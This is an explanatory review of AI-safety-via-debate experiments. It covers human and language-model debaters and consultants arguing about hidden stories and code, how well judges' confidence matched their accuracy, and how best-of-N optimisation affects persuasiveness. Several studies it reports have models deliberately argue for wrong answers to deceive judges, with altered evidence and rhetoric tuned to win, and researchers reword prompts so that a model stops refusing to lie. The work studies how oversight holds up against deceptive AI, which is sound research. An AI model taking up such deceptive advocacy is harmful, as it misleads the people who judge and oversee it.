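Judges received the logarithmic score, whose best possible value is zero. The table leaves out the penalty of 0.05 for each extra round.

| Final confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 60% | −0.74 | −1.32 |
| 70% | −0.51 | −1.74 |
| 80% | −0.32 | −2.32 |
| 90% | −0.15 | −3.32 |
| 95% | −0.07 | −4.32 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 |

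A judge who raises their confidence from 90% to 99% gains 0.14 points if right and loses 3.32 if wrong. This is worthwhile only if the judge is right more than 96% of the time. A bar graph on the screen showed judges their score under each possible correct answer. The group ranked judges by average score on a leaderboard but paid them by the hour.

The length penalty was small so that judges would keep asking questions while in doubt. Michael and colleagues calculated that a judge at 90% should continue for another round even if it adds only two percentage points of confidence. An overconfident judge underestimates the benefit of continuing, and so has a reason to end the debate before anyone can correct a mistake. A judge who is 99% confident expects to lose only 0.08 points by stopping, so at most one more round seems worth the penalty. If such a judge is right only 88% of the time, stopping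 at 99% loses 0.81 points on average, and several more rounds could be worth their penalties.

### Accuracy and calibration

The last two rows of this table are calculated from the published averages. One adds back 0.05 for every round, which gives the highest average the judges could have had without the length penalty. The other is the score of an imaginary judge who always states a confidence equal to the accuracy in that condition.

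| | Human debate | Human consultancy | AI debate | AI consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Final ECE | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Average score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |
| Without length penalty, at best | −0.76 | −1.04 | −1.01 | −0.95 |
| Same confidence every time | −0.63 | −0.83 | −0.76 | −0.72 |

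The ten-point advantage of human debate over human consultancy is statistically significant (p = 0.04). The group found no significant difference between AI debate and AI consultancy. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 was less successful at deceiving judges. They were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that catching the model in a clumsy lie gave judges a strong clue, whereas an honest consultant gave them no comparable reason for trust.

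A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would have scored −1. Only judges of human debates beat this on average. The length penalty is part of the reason, but even without it, judges of human consultancies and AI debates did no better than a judge who stayed at 50%, although they picked the right answer about three times in four. Their overconfident errors cancelled the gains from their correct verdicts. One wrong verdict at 99% confidence in every 25 sessions lowers the average by 0.27.

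The last row is a stricter comparison. In all four conditions, judges would have scored higher by reporting the same confidence in every debate. They couldn't have known the best number in advance, but the comparison shows that varying their confidence did more harm than good. Judges who were reliably more confident in their better verdicts would have beaten the constant answer.

Human debate had the lowest final ECE, though the group gave no margin of error for these figures. Michael and colleagues also pooled the probabilities that judges gave on every turn. In this pooled data, judges in all four conditions were overconfident when they said 90% or more. Below 90%, they tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. A likely explanation is that a judge who says 70% in a debate has already heard an opponent attack the favoured answer, while a judge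 who says 70% in a consultancy has heard only one side.

The pooled probabilities may not all reflect what judges believed, because the score depended only on the final probability and judges could use earlier ones to pressure a debater. In one AI consultancy, a judge who had threatened to vote against the model unless it produced new evidence went from 50% to 99% against its answer, then back to 50% on the next turn. This looks more like bargaining than a change of belief. AI debates had the lowest ECE on the pooled probabilities, but Michael and colleagues attribute that to the many turns on which judges stayed between 50% and 60%, where they were better calibrated than elsewhere.

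Bargaining can't explain the result for verdicts in human debates. When judges gave 95% or more, they were wrong 12% of the time, though they should have been wrong at most 5% of the time. The error rate for all human debates was 16%, so keeping only the near-certain verdicts would have cut the error rate by only a quarter. The paper does not include the number of verdicts that reached 95%. If 100 of the 154 did, 12 of them were wrong, which is half of the 24 errors in the whole condition. Setting aside the other 54 verdicts would then have meant losing 42 right answers to avoid 12 wrong ones.

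Bad questions caused some of these errors. After each session, the debaters, who knew the story, rated whether the answer marked correct was right. They called it arguable in 10% of cases and leaned towards calling it wrong in another 3%. From these ratings, Michael and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would agree with the marked answers only about 92.5% of the time. A judge who understood the story perfectly might therefore be 99% confident and still be marked wrong. But a calibrated judge would have allowed for bad questions, since the instructions asked for the answer that the question's writer had chosen. An accuracy of 88% is also below the estimate for an ideal judge.

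### How sure judges were when they were wrong

Michael and colleagues do not report judges' average confidence in wrong verdicts, but they published 20 randomly chosen transcripts, five from each condition. Judges were wrong in three of these, with final confidences of 80%, 90% and 99%. Their confidence averaged 90% in the wrong verdicts and 95% in the 17 right ones. Three errors are too few for a firm estimate, but in this sample confidence alone would have given a reader little help in finding the wrong verdicts. The group also published several transcripts chosen to illustrate particular points, and judges were wrong in three of those.

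| Story | Condition | Random or picked | Confidence in the wrong answer one round earlier | Final confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Out of the Iron Womb!* | AI consultancy | Random | 50% | 99% |
| *Jupiter's Joke* | Human debate | Random | 50% | 90% |
| *The Spy in the Elevator* | AI consultancy | Random | 50% | 80% |
| *Stalemate in Space* | Human debate | Picked | 67% | 99% |
| *The Avenger* | Human debate | Picked | 50% | 70% |
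| *The Cool War* | Human consultancy | Picked | 50% | 60% |

In all six cases, the judge ended the session immediately after becoming more confident, so nobody could respond to the judge's final reasoning. However, a sudden jump in confidence is not a reliable warning of a wrong verdict, because in nine of the 17 sessions that ended correctly, the judge had also been at 50% or lower one round before the end. One judge gave the right answer 99% after a single round of an AI debate, with a joke instead of a reason.

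In a debate about the meaning of the title of the story *Jupiter's Joke*, the honest debater said that some stolen emeralds were on Jupiter. The opponent quoted a passage showing that they were hidden on Mars, and the honest debater admitted reading too quickly. The judge, who had already objected to an earlier quote, concluded that the honest debater had lied twice and wrote, "I feel comfortable voting for A just for that fact alone." The judge also noted that neither side had shown evidence of a joke.

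In *Stalemate in Space*, the honest debater lied. The debate was over whether an officer, Perat, manipulated a woman, Evelyn, or trusted her because she had fooled him. To counter the argument that Perat had manipulated Evelyn into shooting her father, the honest debater claimed that a different woman had shot him. The opponent then produced quotes placing Evelyn alone with Perat, and the judge became 99% confident in the wrong answer, that Perat had manipulated her. The honest debater had also quoted a line saying that Perat accepted Evelyn at face value, and exposing the lie did not undermine that evidence.

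Irving and colleagues wanted judges to vote against any debater caught in a lie, because a debater playing perfectly would then never lie. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule because honest human debaters sometimes misread a story. Judges still tended to decide strongly against anyone caught in an obvious lie. The confidence this justifies depends on how much more often judges catch dishonest debaters than honest ones. Suppose judges catch 40% of dishonest debaters in a false statement and 10% of honest ones. A judge who starts at 50% and catches a debater should then be 80% sure that the debater is on the wrong side. The same judge should be 99% sure only if judges catch dishonest debaters 99 times as often as honest ones.

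The judge got the question about *Out of the Iron Womb!* wrong because they distrusted an honest adviser, GPT-4. The question was why a murderer was after the main character, and GPT-4 correctly argued that the story never says. This was difficult to prove with quotes. The judge kept asking for more evidence, became suspicious because GPT-4 provided it only when asked, and ended up 99% confident in the wrong answer.

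*The Cool War* led to a much milder error. The question was why a Russian spy had sold weapons to two Cubans, and the right answer was that he wanted to use them as scapegoats. The decisive evidence was an invoice that he took from them and left in a stolen car. In a human debate on this question, the honest debater quoted the passage about the invoice, and the judge ended with 99% confidence in the right answer. In the human consultancy, the dishonest consultant mentioned that the spy had pocketed the invoice but not that he had planted it. The judge asked for evidence through eleven turns and stopped at 60% confidence in the wrong answer, noting that the consultant might be hiding something.

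### Which mistakes leave a judge in doubt

Michael and colleagues read every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict and tagged each with one or more causes. The percentages correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies. These are the most common causes and a few rarer ones that relate to confidence.

| Cause | Wrong debates | Wrong consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side failed to present important evidence | 46% | 20% |
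| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side exploited a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Debaters did not respond to each other | 21% | 0% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| Judge switched sides and stopped at once | 8% | 4% |
| Session was confusing even for an attentive judge | 4% | 4% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | n/a | 52% |

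The group did not break these causes down by the judge's confidence, so any link has to be inferred from how each mistake happens. Judges who misread a question or overlook an argument don't know it, so the mistake doesn't make them less certain. An appeal to a false intuition may even make them more certain, because the wrong answer fits what they already expect. A confusing session, however, gives a judge an obvious reason for doubt. In one debate, both answers were wrong because the question's writer had made a mistake, and the judge called the round deeply confusing and ended at 60%. Confusion accounted for only one of the 24 wrong debates, so most errors had causes that a judge would not have noticed.

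Missing evidence affects judges' confidence differently in consultancy and debate. A consultancy judge knows that the consultant may be withholding evidence, and in *The Cool War* this kept the judge close to 50%. In a debate, if the honest debater overlooks the best passage, the judge may conclude that no such passage exists. Weak honest debaters are therefore a likely source of confident errors in debate, even though judges make fewer errors overall in that format. Knowing that a consultant might be hiding evidence did not make judges cautious enough in general, since judges in human consultancies were overconfident even when their confidence was below 90%.

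Stopping early can lead to either kind of error. The judge in *The Avenger* ended the debate after one round with 70% confidence in the wrong answer, expecting no useful follow-up. Michael and colleagues present this as an example of a highly confident judgment, but its score of −1.74 was a much smaller penalty than the −6.64 for a wrong verdict at 99%. Other judges stopped after one round at 99%, and some of them were right. A judge who feels certain has little reason to continue, so early stopping may be a result of overconfidence as well as a cause of error.

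A third of the debates with wrong verdicts ended after one round or immediately after the judge switched sides. The group proposes requiring at least one more round in both situations. If this rule had corrected all eight errors, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%, but the extra round could also have given a dishonest debater time to win over a judge who was right. The rule also wouldn't cover sudden jumps in confidence without a change of side, such as the one from 67% to 99% in *Stalemate in Space*.

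Better judging may help more. The top half of the judges were right in at least 90% of human debates. Two of them, who co-wrote the paper, made no mistakes in the 36 they judged between them. A judge with an error rate of 8% would have about a 5% chance of doing the same, so the result shows considerable skill but doesn't establish that careful judges are nearly infallible. More skilled honest debaters should also overlook less evidence. Michael and colleagues point out that dishonest debaters would improve too, and that the debaters in their study may not have found the best strategies for arguing the wrong side.

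### The hope that debate fails gracefully

Michael and colleagues saw little sign of obfuscated arguments in their debates, and they note several differences from the physics debates that might explain this. Their debaters could support claims with verified quotes, and judges could ask about anything they did not understand. The physics team had also chosen tricky questions and tested the limits of the best debaters. On harder questions, both sides might produce arguments too complex for the judge to follow, which would leave the debate in a stalemate.

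Michael and colleagues hoped that asking judges for probabilities would let debate "fail gracefully" in such cases, ending with no answer rather than a confident mistake. They added that this requires well-calibrated judges, and that their judges still had trouble with calibration at high confidence.

Samuel Bowman, who led the group, let judges decline to decide as part of the method. His slides for *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describe a judge who may refuse to side with either debater if neither makes a compelling case. In the talk, he gives the example of a judge who finds one debater clear and cooperative but still answers 50–50 because that debater has not fully proved the case. He calls this preferring precision over recall, meaning that many debates may end undecided as long as the judge is right in those that are decided.

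The 2023 results allow a rough check of that condition. If a debate counts as decided when the judge gave 95% or more, the precision was 88%. In the 20 random transcripts, only one judge finished below 80%. Most of these questions may have been easy to settle, since the judges were right in 17 of the 20 sessions. But the sample contains little evidence of judges using the option Bowman describes, and even a judge who is willing to stay at 50% must first recognise that an argument falls short. In the debates that ended in confident errors, the judges thought they had a good reason to decide.

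Training would put more pressure on this weak point, because the plan in Bowman's slides is to reward debaters according to the judge's confidence in their answers. Michael and colleagues recommend giving judges calibration training and constant feedback. They also recommend that people keep checking a model after it has learned to imitate the judges' verdicts. Bowman ends the slides by asking whether human judges have blind spots that training cannot remove, and what to do if even the simplest argument for an answer is too complex for any judge.

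### Code debates with judges who could not program

The judges in the 2023 experiment lacked only a story they could have read in about half an hour. People overseeing advanced AI may lack knowledge that takes years to acquire. To approximate this, the New York group later asked people without programming experience to judge debates about code. Each question showed a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and the judge decided which output was correct. Either a language model argued for each output, or a single model, acting as a consultant, argued for one of them. Judges could also search the web.

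The group ran two pilots, each with ten debates, ten consultancies and five judges. All the judges had worked on the experiments for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), a study of language-model debaters that also used QuALITY. The first pilot used fairly easy questions and GPT-4 Turbo. The model could not defend wrong outputs convincingly. When one judge asked it to justify a wrong output, its justification was that the function followed an abstract logic that did not depend on the characters in the text. Another judge worked through the function by hand.

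For the second pilot, the researchers switched to harder questions and to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The model refused to help when the instructions hinted at lying, so they removed every such hint. They also gave the dishonest side a record of the program's steps that another copy of the model had altered to support the wrong output. The arguments improved only slightly, and on these questions the models made obvious mistakes even when defending the right output.

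The researchers took the judges' success in the consultancies as a sign that the test had failed, because the models were not skilled liars. They dropped the project in that form but did not count it as evidence against debate. The project also provides almost no evidence about confident errors, because judges were fooled too rarely to measure how sure they were when it happened.

Repeating the same evidence can be enough to win a hesitant verdict. One judge was not very confident but sided with a consultant because it "provided the same evidence no matter how I asked questions". The evidence was a list of four values from the program's memory, and one of them was wrong, although the consultant's output was correct. A judge who could not program had no easy way to notice the error.

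The researchers thought AI companies might have models that lacked the usual safety training and would lie more convincingly. They also considered training Llama 3, an open model, to argue for wrong answers, but expected this to take a lot of work.

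## Language-model debaters optimised for persuasiveness

The code debates failed as a test because the models lied too clumsily to fool anyone. An earlier project by Akbir Khan, John Hughes, Dan Valentine and colleagues at University College London, Anthropic and several other organisations had already made language models more persuasive without training them. Their experiments, run between November 2023 and January 2024, found that greater persuasiveness made judges more accurate when two models debated and less accurate when one model advised them alone. Their paper, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also reports more hopeful results on confidence than the New York experiment. Human judges of these debates were underconfident, and about two thirds of their wrong verdicts had a confidence below 75%.

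### Three rounds with checked quotes

Khan and colleagues kept the hidden-story design and the science fiction from QuALITY. They used only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous. This should have removed most of the disputed questions that caused problems in the New York experiment.

Each debate lasted three rounds. Both debaters wrote at the same time, with at most 150 words each per round. They made their opening arguments in the first round, criticised each other in the second and defended themselves in the third. A consultant had up to 300 words per round, so the judge read up to 900 words of argument in either format. Before each argument, the model could reason in a private scratchpad.

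Judges saw which quotes a program had verified, and the researchers told them to trust only those. Under the early instructions, a model judge gave invented quotes as much credit as verified ones until the researchers made the wording stricter.

Both debaters received the same instructions apart from the answer they had to defend. Safety-trained models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, especially when the instructions said it was wrong. Concessions make debate look good by making the judge's choice easy, but they would be no help with a model that was willing to lie. The researchers therefore tuned their instructions to win more debates, not to make judges more accurate. This penalised concessions, because conceding loses the debate.

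### Choosing the most persuasive argument

The main way of making a debater more persuasive was best-of-N sampling. In each round it works as follows:

1. The debater writes N different arguments for its side. The researchers tried values of N up to 32.
2. A preference model reads the debate so far with each candidate argument added. This model was GPT-4-Turbo, and like the judge it had not seen the story. In place of the opponent's next argument it sees a stock sentence that claims victory without giving reasons.
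3. The preference model gives the probability that the debater's answer is right, and the debater submits the argument with the highest probability.

In one example, the debater had to argue that a narrator did not admire a character, Gorb, whom he suspected of being a fraud. One argument raised the preference model's confidence in this answer to 99.98%, and another raised it to 95.4%. Either would have won easily, but best-of-N sampling selected the first because it produced higher confidence. The method therefore increases both the judge's confidence and the number of wins, whether the answer is true or false.

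The researchers also tried critique-and-refinement. A second model with access to the story wrote several criticisms of an argument. A preference model picked the most helpful criticism, and the debater rewrote the argument. This improved debaters less than best-of-N sampling did. It also produced more concessions, since criticisms of the dishonest debater's argument could include requests for evidence that the story did not contain.

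The benefit of extra candidate arguments shrank quickly. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, a GPT-4-Turbo debater choosing among 16 arguments won 53% of its debates against a version choosing among four and 50% against one choosing among eight. The choice of model mattered more. GPT-4-Turbo with 32 candidates won 82% of its debates against GPT-3.5-Turbo with eight.

### Elo ratings for each side

Khan and colleagues compared debaters using Elo ratings, a system from chess that estimates skill from wins and losses. They made 20 debaters by applying different amounts of optimisation to four language models. Each debater played four matches against opponents of similar standing, over 291 questions. Every pair argued each question from both sides, so the ratings measure persuasiveness regardless of which answer is true.

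The researchers then used the correct answers to give each debater two ratings, $E^C$ for debates in which it defended the correct answer and $E^I$ for those in which it defended the wrong one. When two copies of the same model debate, the honest side's chance of winning depends on the gap between them:

$$\Pr(\text{honest side wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E^I - E^C)/400}}$$

When a model's honest and dishonest ratings are equal, the judge is right half the time. Accuracy rises to 64% when the honest rating is 100 points higher, 76% at 200 points and 88% at 350 points. Making a model more persuasive therefore improves verdicts only if its honest rating rises more than its dishonest one.

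Models had higher ratings when they defended the correct answer, and the gap was wider for the more persuasive debaters. To check whether this led to better verdicts, the researchers had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. This also held when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo replaced GPT-4-Turbo as judge, though GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate.

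In consultancy, by contrast, the judge's accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, because optimisation helped the dishonest consultants more than the honest ones.

### Why an opponent changes the effect

Part of the decline in consultancy is arithmetic. Let $w_C$ be the share of honest consultants who win the judge's vote and $w_I$ the share of dishonest ones who do. Then

$$\text{win rate} = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_C + w_I), \qquad \text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_C + 1 - w_I).$$

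If consultants win 80% of the time, the judge's accuracy cannot be above 70%. It reaches 70% only if every honest consultant wins and 60% of the dishonest ones do too. If consultants always win, the judge's accuracy is exactly 50%. Debate has no such limit. When two copies of a model argue, one wins and the other loses, so the model's win rate is always 50%, and the judge may be right every time.

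Khan and colleagues suggest that dishonest consultants gained more from optimisation because safety training had already made the models good advocates for correct answers, while optimisation let them explore deceptive ways of defending wrong ones. Consistent with this, the preference model's ratings varied more among candidate arguments for wrong answers, so the dishonest side had more to gain from choosing the best of 16.

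In a debate, the honest side can reply. GPT-4-Turbo, used as a preference model, rated the dishonest debater's arguments less convincing with each round and the honest debater's more convincing. Verified quotes probably helped the honest side too. More persuasive debaters used more of them and invented fewer quotes. Compared with seeing both arguments and quotes, a model judge was less accurate with arguments alone and much more accurate with quotes alone. A story usually contains more evidence for the true answer than for the false one, so a debater who is better at finding evidence gains more on the honest side. If that is the mechanism, the result depends on evidence that the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues accept this, writing that without verified quotes a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct.

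### Accuracy of human and model judges

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The figures for debate and consultancy come from GPT-4-Turbo experts that chose among 16 arguments. The human figure in the last column comes from the annotators who built QuALITY. For the model judge, debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between guessing and having read the story, while consultancy closed about a seventh of it.

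Each human judge worked with two versions of debate and consultancy, one with finished transcripts and one in which the judge could question the models between rounds. Debate was significantly better than consultancy both without questions (p = 0.001) and with them (p = 0.048). Asking questions made no difference to accuracy in debates, which surprised the researchers because judges can use questions to steer a debate towards whatever is still unclear.

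Persuasiveness also mattered with human judges, but less consistently. People judged debates between weaker debaters, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, less accurately than debates between GPT-4-Turbo debaters. Their accuracy was nearly the same for both weaker debaters, although the two were 139 Elo points apart, a larger gap than the one between the better of them and GPT-4-Turbo. The Elo ratings came from model judges, so people and models are apparently persuaded by different things.

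### What a 75% cutoff removes

Human judges split 100% between the two answers in steps of five points. They could not choose 50% or give either answer more than 95%, so every verdict had a confidence between 55% and 95%.

Khan and colleagues used these ratings to measure selective accuracy. In the debates without questions, a threshold of 75% kept 65% of the verdicts, and 94% of those were right. Since about 88% of all verdicts were right, it is possible to work out what the threshold removed. Out of 100 debates:

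| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% to 95% | 65 | 61 | 4 | 94% |
| 55% to 70% | 35 | 27 | 8 | 77% |
| All | 100 | 88 | 12 | 88% |

The judges' confidence was below the threshold in roughly two thirds of the wrong verdicts. The published figures are rounded, so the true share could be between 63% and 72%. The judges' doubts were therefore a useful warning. By contrast, judges in the New York human debates were wrong 12% of the time when they were at least 95% confident.

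The second row also shows the underconfidence, as these judges claimed to be at most 70% sure and were right 77% of the time. Khan and colleagues found underconfidence in debates with and without questions. They contrast it with earlier work in which people working with AI suggestions became overconfident.

Of every 100 verdicts, the threshold discards 27 right ones and eight wrong ones. A developer who needs clean training labels and has plenty of questions can drop those 35, which halves the share of false labels. A developer who needs an answer to every question has to send them to another debate or to an expert. At every threshold, the remaining verdicts were more accurate in debate than in consultancy.

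The 94% accuracy among verdicts rated 75% or more comes mostly from the judges' general accuracy rather than their ability to sense a mistake. Judges gave such ratings to about 69% of their right verdicts and 33% of their wrong ones, so a high rating was only about twice as common when the judge was right. If ratings were equally informative on questions that judges get right half the time, only 68% of the verdicts above the threshold would be right. A threshold chosen on easy questions could therefore let through many more errors on hard ones.

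The sample of confident errors is also small. The published error rates imply that the human judges gave about 490 verdicts on debates, about 240 of them on debates without questions. That leaves nine or ten wrong verdicts at 75% confidence or above. Khan and colleagues do not report how many of these were at 90% or 95%, where a reader would be least likely to check the verdict.

### Brier scores and calibration curves

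Khan and colleagues plotted the judges' Brier scores without listing the values. The scores were lower in debate than in consultancy, which they treat as a sign of better calibration. Higher accuracy alone can also lower a Brier score. For example, if one judge is right 88% of the time and another 78% of the time, and each always reports that percentage as their confidence, both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.106 and the second 0.172.

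The calibration curves are better evidence because they compare judges' confidence with their accuracy at each level of confidence. On this measure, too, judges did better in debate than in consultancy. Scores also varied less from judge to judge in debate, mainly because dishonest consultants fooled some judges much more easily than others.

The figures for the 75% threshold give an idea of how much the ratings contributed. Replacing every rating above the threshold with 94% and every rating below it with 77% would give a Brier score of 0.099, only slightly better than the 0.106 for saying 88% every time. Two thirds of the errors were rated below the threshold, but the gain is small because most of the verdicts rated below it were right. The full set of ratings has finer steps and may contain somewhat more information.

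### The causes of the wrong verdicts

Khan and colleagues read all 161 wrong verdicts among the 953 in their final human experiment, along with the judges' explanations, and assigned one or more causes to each. Judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies.

| Cause | Wrong debates | Wrong consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side chose poor quotes | 67% | 13% |
| Honest debater did not answer the opponent | 26% | n/a |
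| Right answer was hard to show with quotes | 26% | 5% |
| Judge misread the transcript or missed evidence | 25% | 11% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | n/a | 74% |
| Judge trusted a consultant who gave no plausible evidence | n/a | 14% |

The most common problem, found in 67% of the debates with wrong verdicts, was poor quoting by the honest debater, who overlooked a decisive passage or repeated an old quote. This could easily leave a judge in doubt between two weak cases, which would fit the finding that two thirds of wrong verdicts fell below the confidence threshold. But the researchers did not sort the causes by confidence, so these may not be the same debates. By contrast, in the New York transcripts, a judge became nearly certain of the wrong answer after an honest consultant was slow to produce evidence. Judges have no warning of some errors. In a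 quarter of the errors, the judge misread something, and in 4% the judge clicked on the wrong answer by mistake.

As a second check, Khan and colleagues pooled the four to eight verdicts that each question had in each format, all based on separately generated transcripts. They added up the judges' confidence in each answer and picked the answer with the higher total. This raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

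This suggests that most errors were specific to a particular judge or transcript. If five judges are each right 88% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 98.6% of the time. If they all fail on the same 12% of questions, pooling their verdicts does not improve accuracy. The actual result is close to what independent mistakes would produce. The researchers could not tell whether pooling corrected mistakes caused by careless judges or by weak honest debaters.

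Simple majority votes also improved accuracy, but votes weighted by confidence did best, which fits the finding that wrong verdicts tended to have lower confidence ratings. The test had only 47 questions, so an accuracy of 95% to 98% means one or two were still wrong after pooling. These errors are more worrying because several judges who had read different transcripts gave more total confidence to the false answer.

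### Trained judges and a cap at 95%

The good calibration was found in a group of judges who had been trained and selected. The researchers hired 30 people at 35 dollars an hour. For a week, the judges practised on 24 easy questions and learned the right answer after each one. In the second week, they judged 24 hard questions without feedback. The researchers then dismissed everyone who was in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges or had written poor explanations, which left 21 people.

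The researchers selected judges by their agreement with one another rather than by accuracy, because real supervisors would not have the correct answers to hard questions. Ranking the judges by accuracy afterwards gave almost the same order, so the filter had removed mostly inaccurate judges. The method might do less well if judges shared a mistaken belief, because it would remove dissenters who were right.

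The human judges also needed training in calibration. During practice, they saw a quadratic score, which rewards honest probabilities in the same way as the Brier score. Many misunderstood it and concluded that the best strategy was always to claim the highest confidence. The researchers then removed the score, told the judges to aim for accurate ratings, and had them spend an hour or two on a calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus.

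The 95% limit makes the results look somewhat better than an open scale would. Suppose a judge feels 99% sure in a group of debates and is right in 96% of them. The judge is overconfident, but can report only 95% on this scale and so appears slightly underconfident. The New York judges could report 99%, and they made some of their worst errors at that level.

The cap cannot explain the whole difference. If judges had been right only 88% of the time at the top of the scale, as in New York, a report of 95% would still have been overconfident. The fixed length of the debates probably helped, since no judge could end a debate after one persuasive speech. In a survey early in the project, 16 of the 21 judges replied, and none said they usually made up their minds after the first round.

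### Overconfident model judges

GPT-4-Turbo read the same transcripts as the human judges and was overconfident in every format. Raising the threshold helped it less than it helped people. Its accuracy was not high even among its most confident verdicts, especially in consultancy.

The model sometimes reversed its verdict when the researchers showed it the same arguments with answers A and B swapped. It was usually less confident in these cases, but in about a quarter of them it was still more than 98% confident. One of two opposite verdicts on the same debate must be wrong, so a model that is this confident in both has made a confident error for a reason unrelated to the arguments.

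The optimisation may have made the overconfidence worse. Khan and colleagues measured the model's confidence with the same instructions that the preference model had used to choose arguments, so the debaters and consultants had selected arguments for scoring highly on the measure later tested for calibration. The two sides' efforts partly cancel out in a debate, but nothing offsets the consultant's efforts in a consultancy, where the model's confidence was least useful.

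Pooling three votes cut the model judge's errors by 19% in debate. In consultancy, pooling slightly reduced its accuracy. Repeated votes remove random mistakes, but they cannot correct a judge who has heard only one side.

### How far the result reaches

Some readers objected that the title *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* presents a finding about one dataset as a general rule, and that "led" would have been more accurate than "leads". They feared that people working on AI policy who saw only the title would think that persuasive AI makes people better informed. Others answered that titles have to be short and that the abstract mattered more. The abstract in the full paper ties the main result to "the QuALITY comprehension task", but the abstract on the conference's page does not.

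The paper itself contains good reasons for the objection. Before turning to QuALITY, the researchers tried debate on ten standard benchmarks, with GPT-4 as both debaters and the judge. Debate did worse than GPT-4 answering alone on all but one of them. They also had GPT-4 debate in front of the weaker Claude 2, which did no better with the debates than without them. On very hard science questions, the debaters did not know enough to make a persuasive case.

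In the experiment that worked, as in New York, the judge's only handicap was not having the story. GPT-4-Turbo judged debates between copies of itself, so it could follow any argument they produced. A supervisor of a more capable system might have all the relevant documents and still not understand them, a limitation that Khan and colleagues acknowledge. In their setting, a judge who feels unsure usually lacks a piece of evidence, which is easy to notice. Judges who cannot follow the reasoning may not notice that they have misunderstood it, so the underconfidence found here may not carry over to them.

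The optimisation was also mild. Choosing the best of 16 arguments can only find arguments that the model already writes fairly often. An argument that it would write once in 10,000 attempts appears about once in 625 rounds. Gradient updates change the model itself, so they can make a rare trick common. The honest side's advantage may therefore hold for arguments like those the model normally writes but not for stranger ones.

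The models had been trained to be honest. Khan and colleagues removed most of the debaters' open concessions, but a model trained this way may still argue less forcefully for a wrong answer than a deceptive model would, which would give the honest side an advantage. The researchers say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

### Debaters who believe the wrong answer

A related problem does not require deception, because a debater may sincerely believe the wrong answer it has to defend. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether a debater's own view affects its success.

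They started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. One asked whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They put each question to four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) five times and treated each model's most frequent answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any that led a model to change its answer, which left 145. The models debated these in three rounds, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

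All four models had higher Elo ratings, in both debate and consultancy, when they defended the answer they had given beforehand. Yet when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments by the same debater, it rated those against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues mention research in which human liars told longer and more elaborate stories, but do not claim that language models work the same way. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a judge who relies on the polish of individual arguments could favour the side the debater rejects.

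The judge probably had opinions of its own, which is an important confound. It chose the same answer in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, whichever models were arguing. Models trained on similar material may share many opinions, so a debater that defended its own belief could have won because the judge already agreed with it, rather than because sincere arguments are stronger. The study also cannot measure the judge's accuracy, because the questions have no correct answers. The judge gave no confidence ratings.

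Even so, the finding suggests another possible explanation for the Elo gap. GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of the QuALITY questions correctly when it could read the story, so on most questions the debater with the correct answer was probably also defending the answer the model itself favoured. The ratings cannot separate these two advantages. On the remaining 7% or 8%, the model would have favoured the wrong answer, so the dishonest debater would be arguing for what it believed and the honest debater for what it thought was false. If conviction is what persuades, these are the questions on which a more persuasive model would make the judge more confident in a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues did not report whether the wrong verdicts were concentrated on those questions.

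## Detective-story debates with manipulative rhetoric

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University (2026) tested particular rhetorical techniques. Khan and colleagues had instead selected whichever arguments a model scored highest, without deciding in advance what should make them persuasive. The Brown team altered one side's speeches in debates about detective stories to appeal to a known bias in human judgement, then asked 369 people who was guilty. On average, the alterations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side. The judges who felt surest were right less than half of the time.

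### Six speeches about a known culprit

The debates covered four short mysteries with published solutions, about a missing quarterback, a stolen necklace, a missing briefcase and a missing school trophy. The honest debater accused the culprit. The dishonest debater accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original mystery had voted most likely to be guilty, so many people had already found each false answer plausible. In the necklace story, the thief is a party guest called Fiona Duncan, and the marks of her pointed heels in the carpet are a clue. The dishonest debater accused Colonel Barrow, who wears a baggy suit with large pockets.

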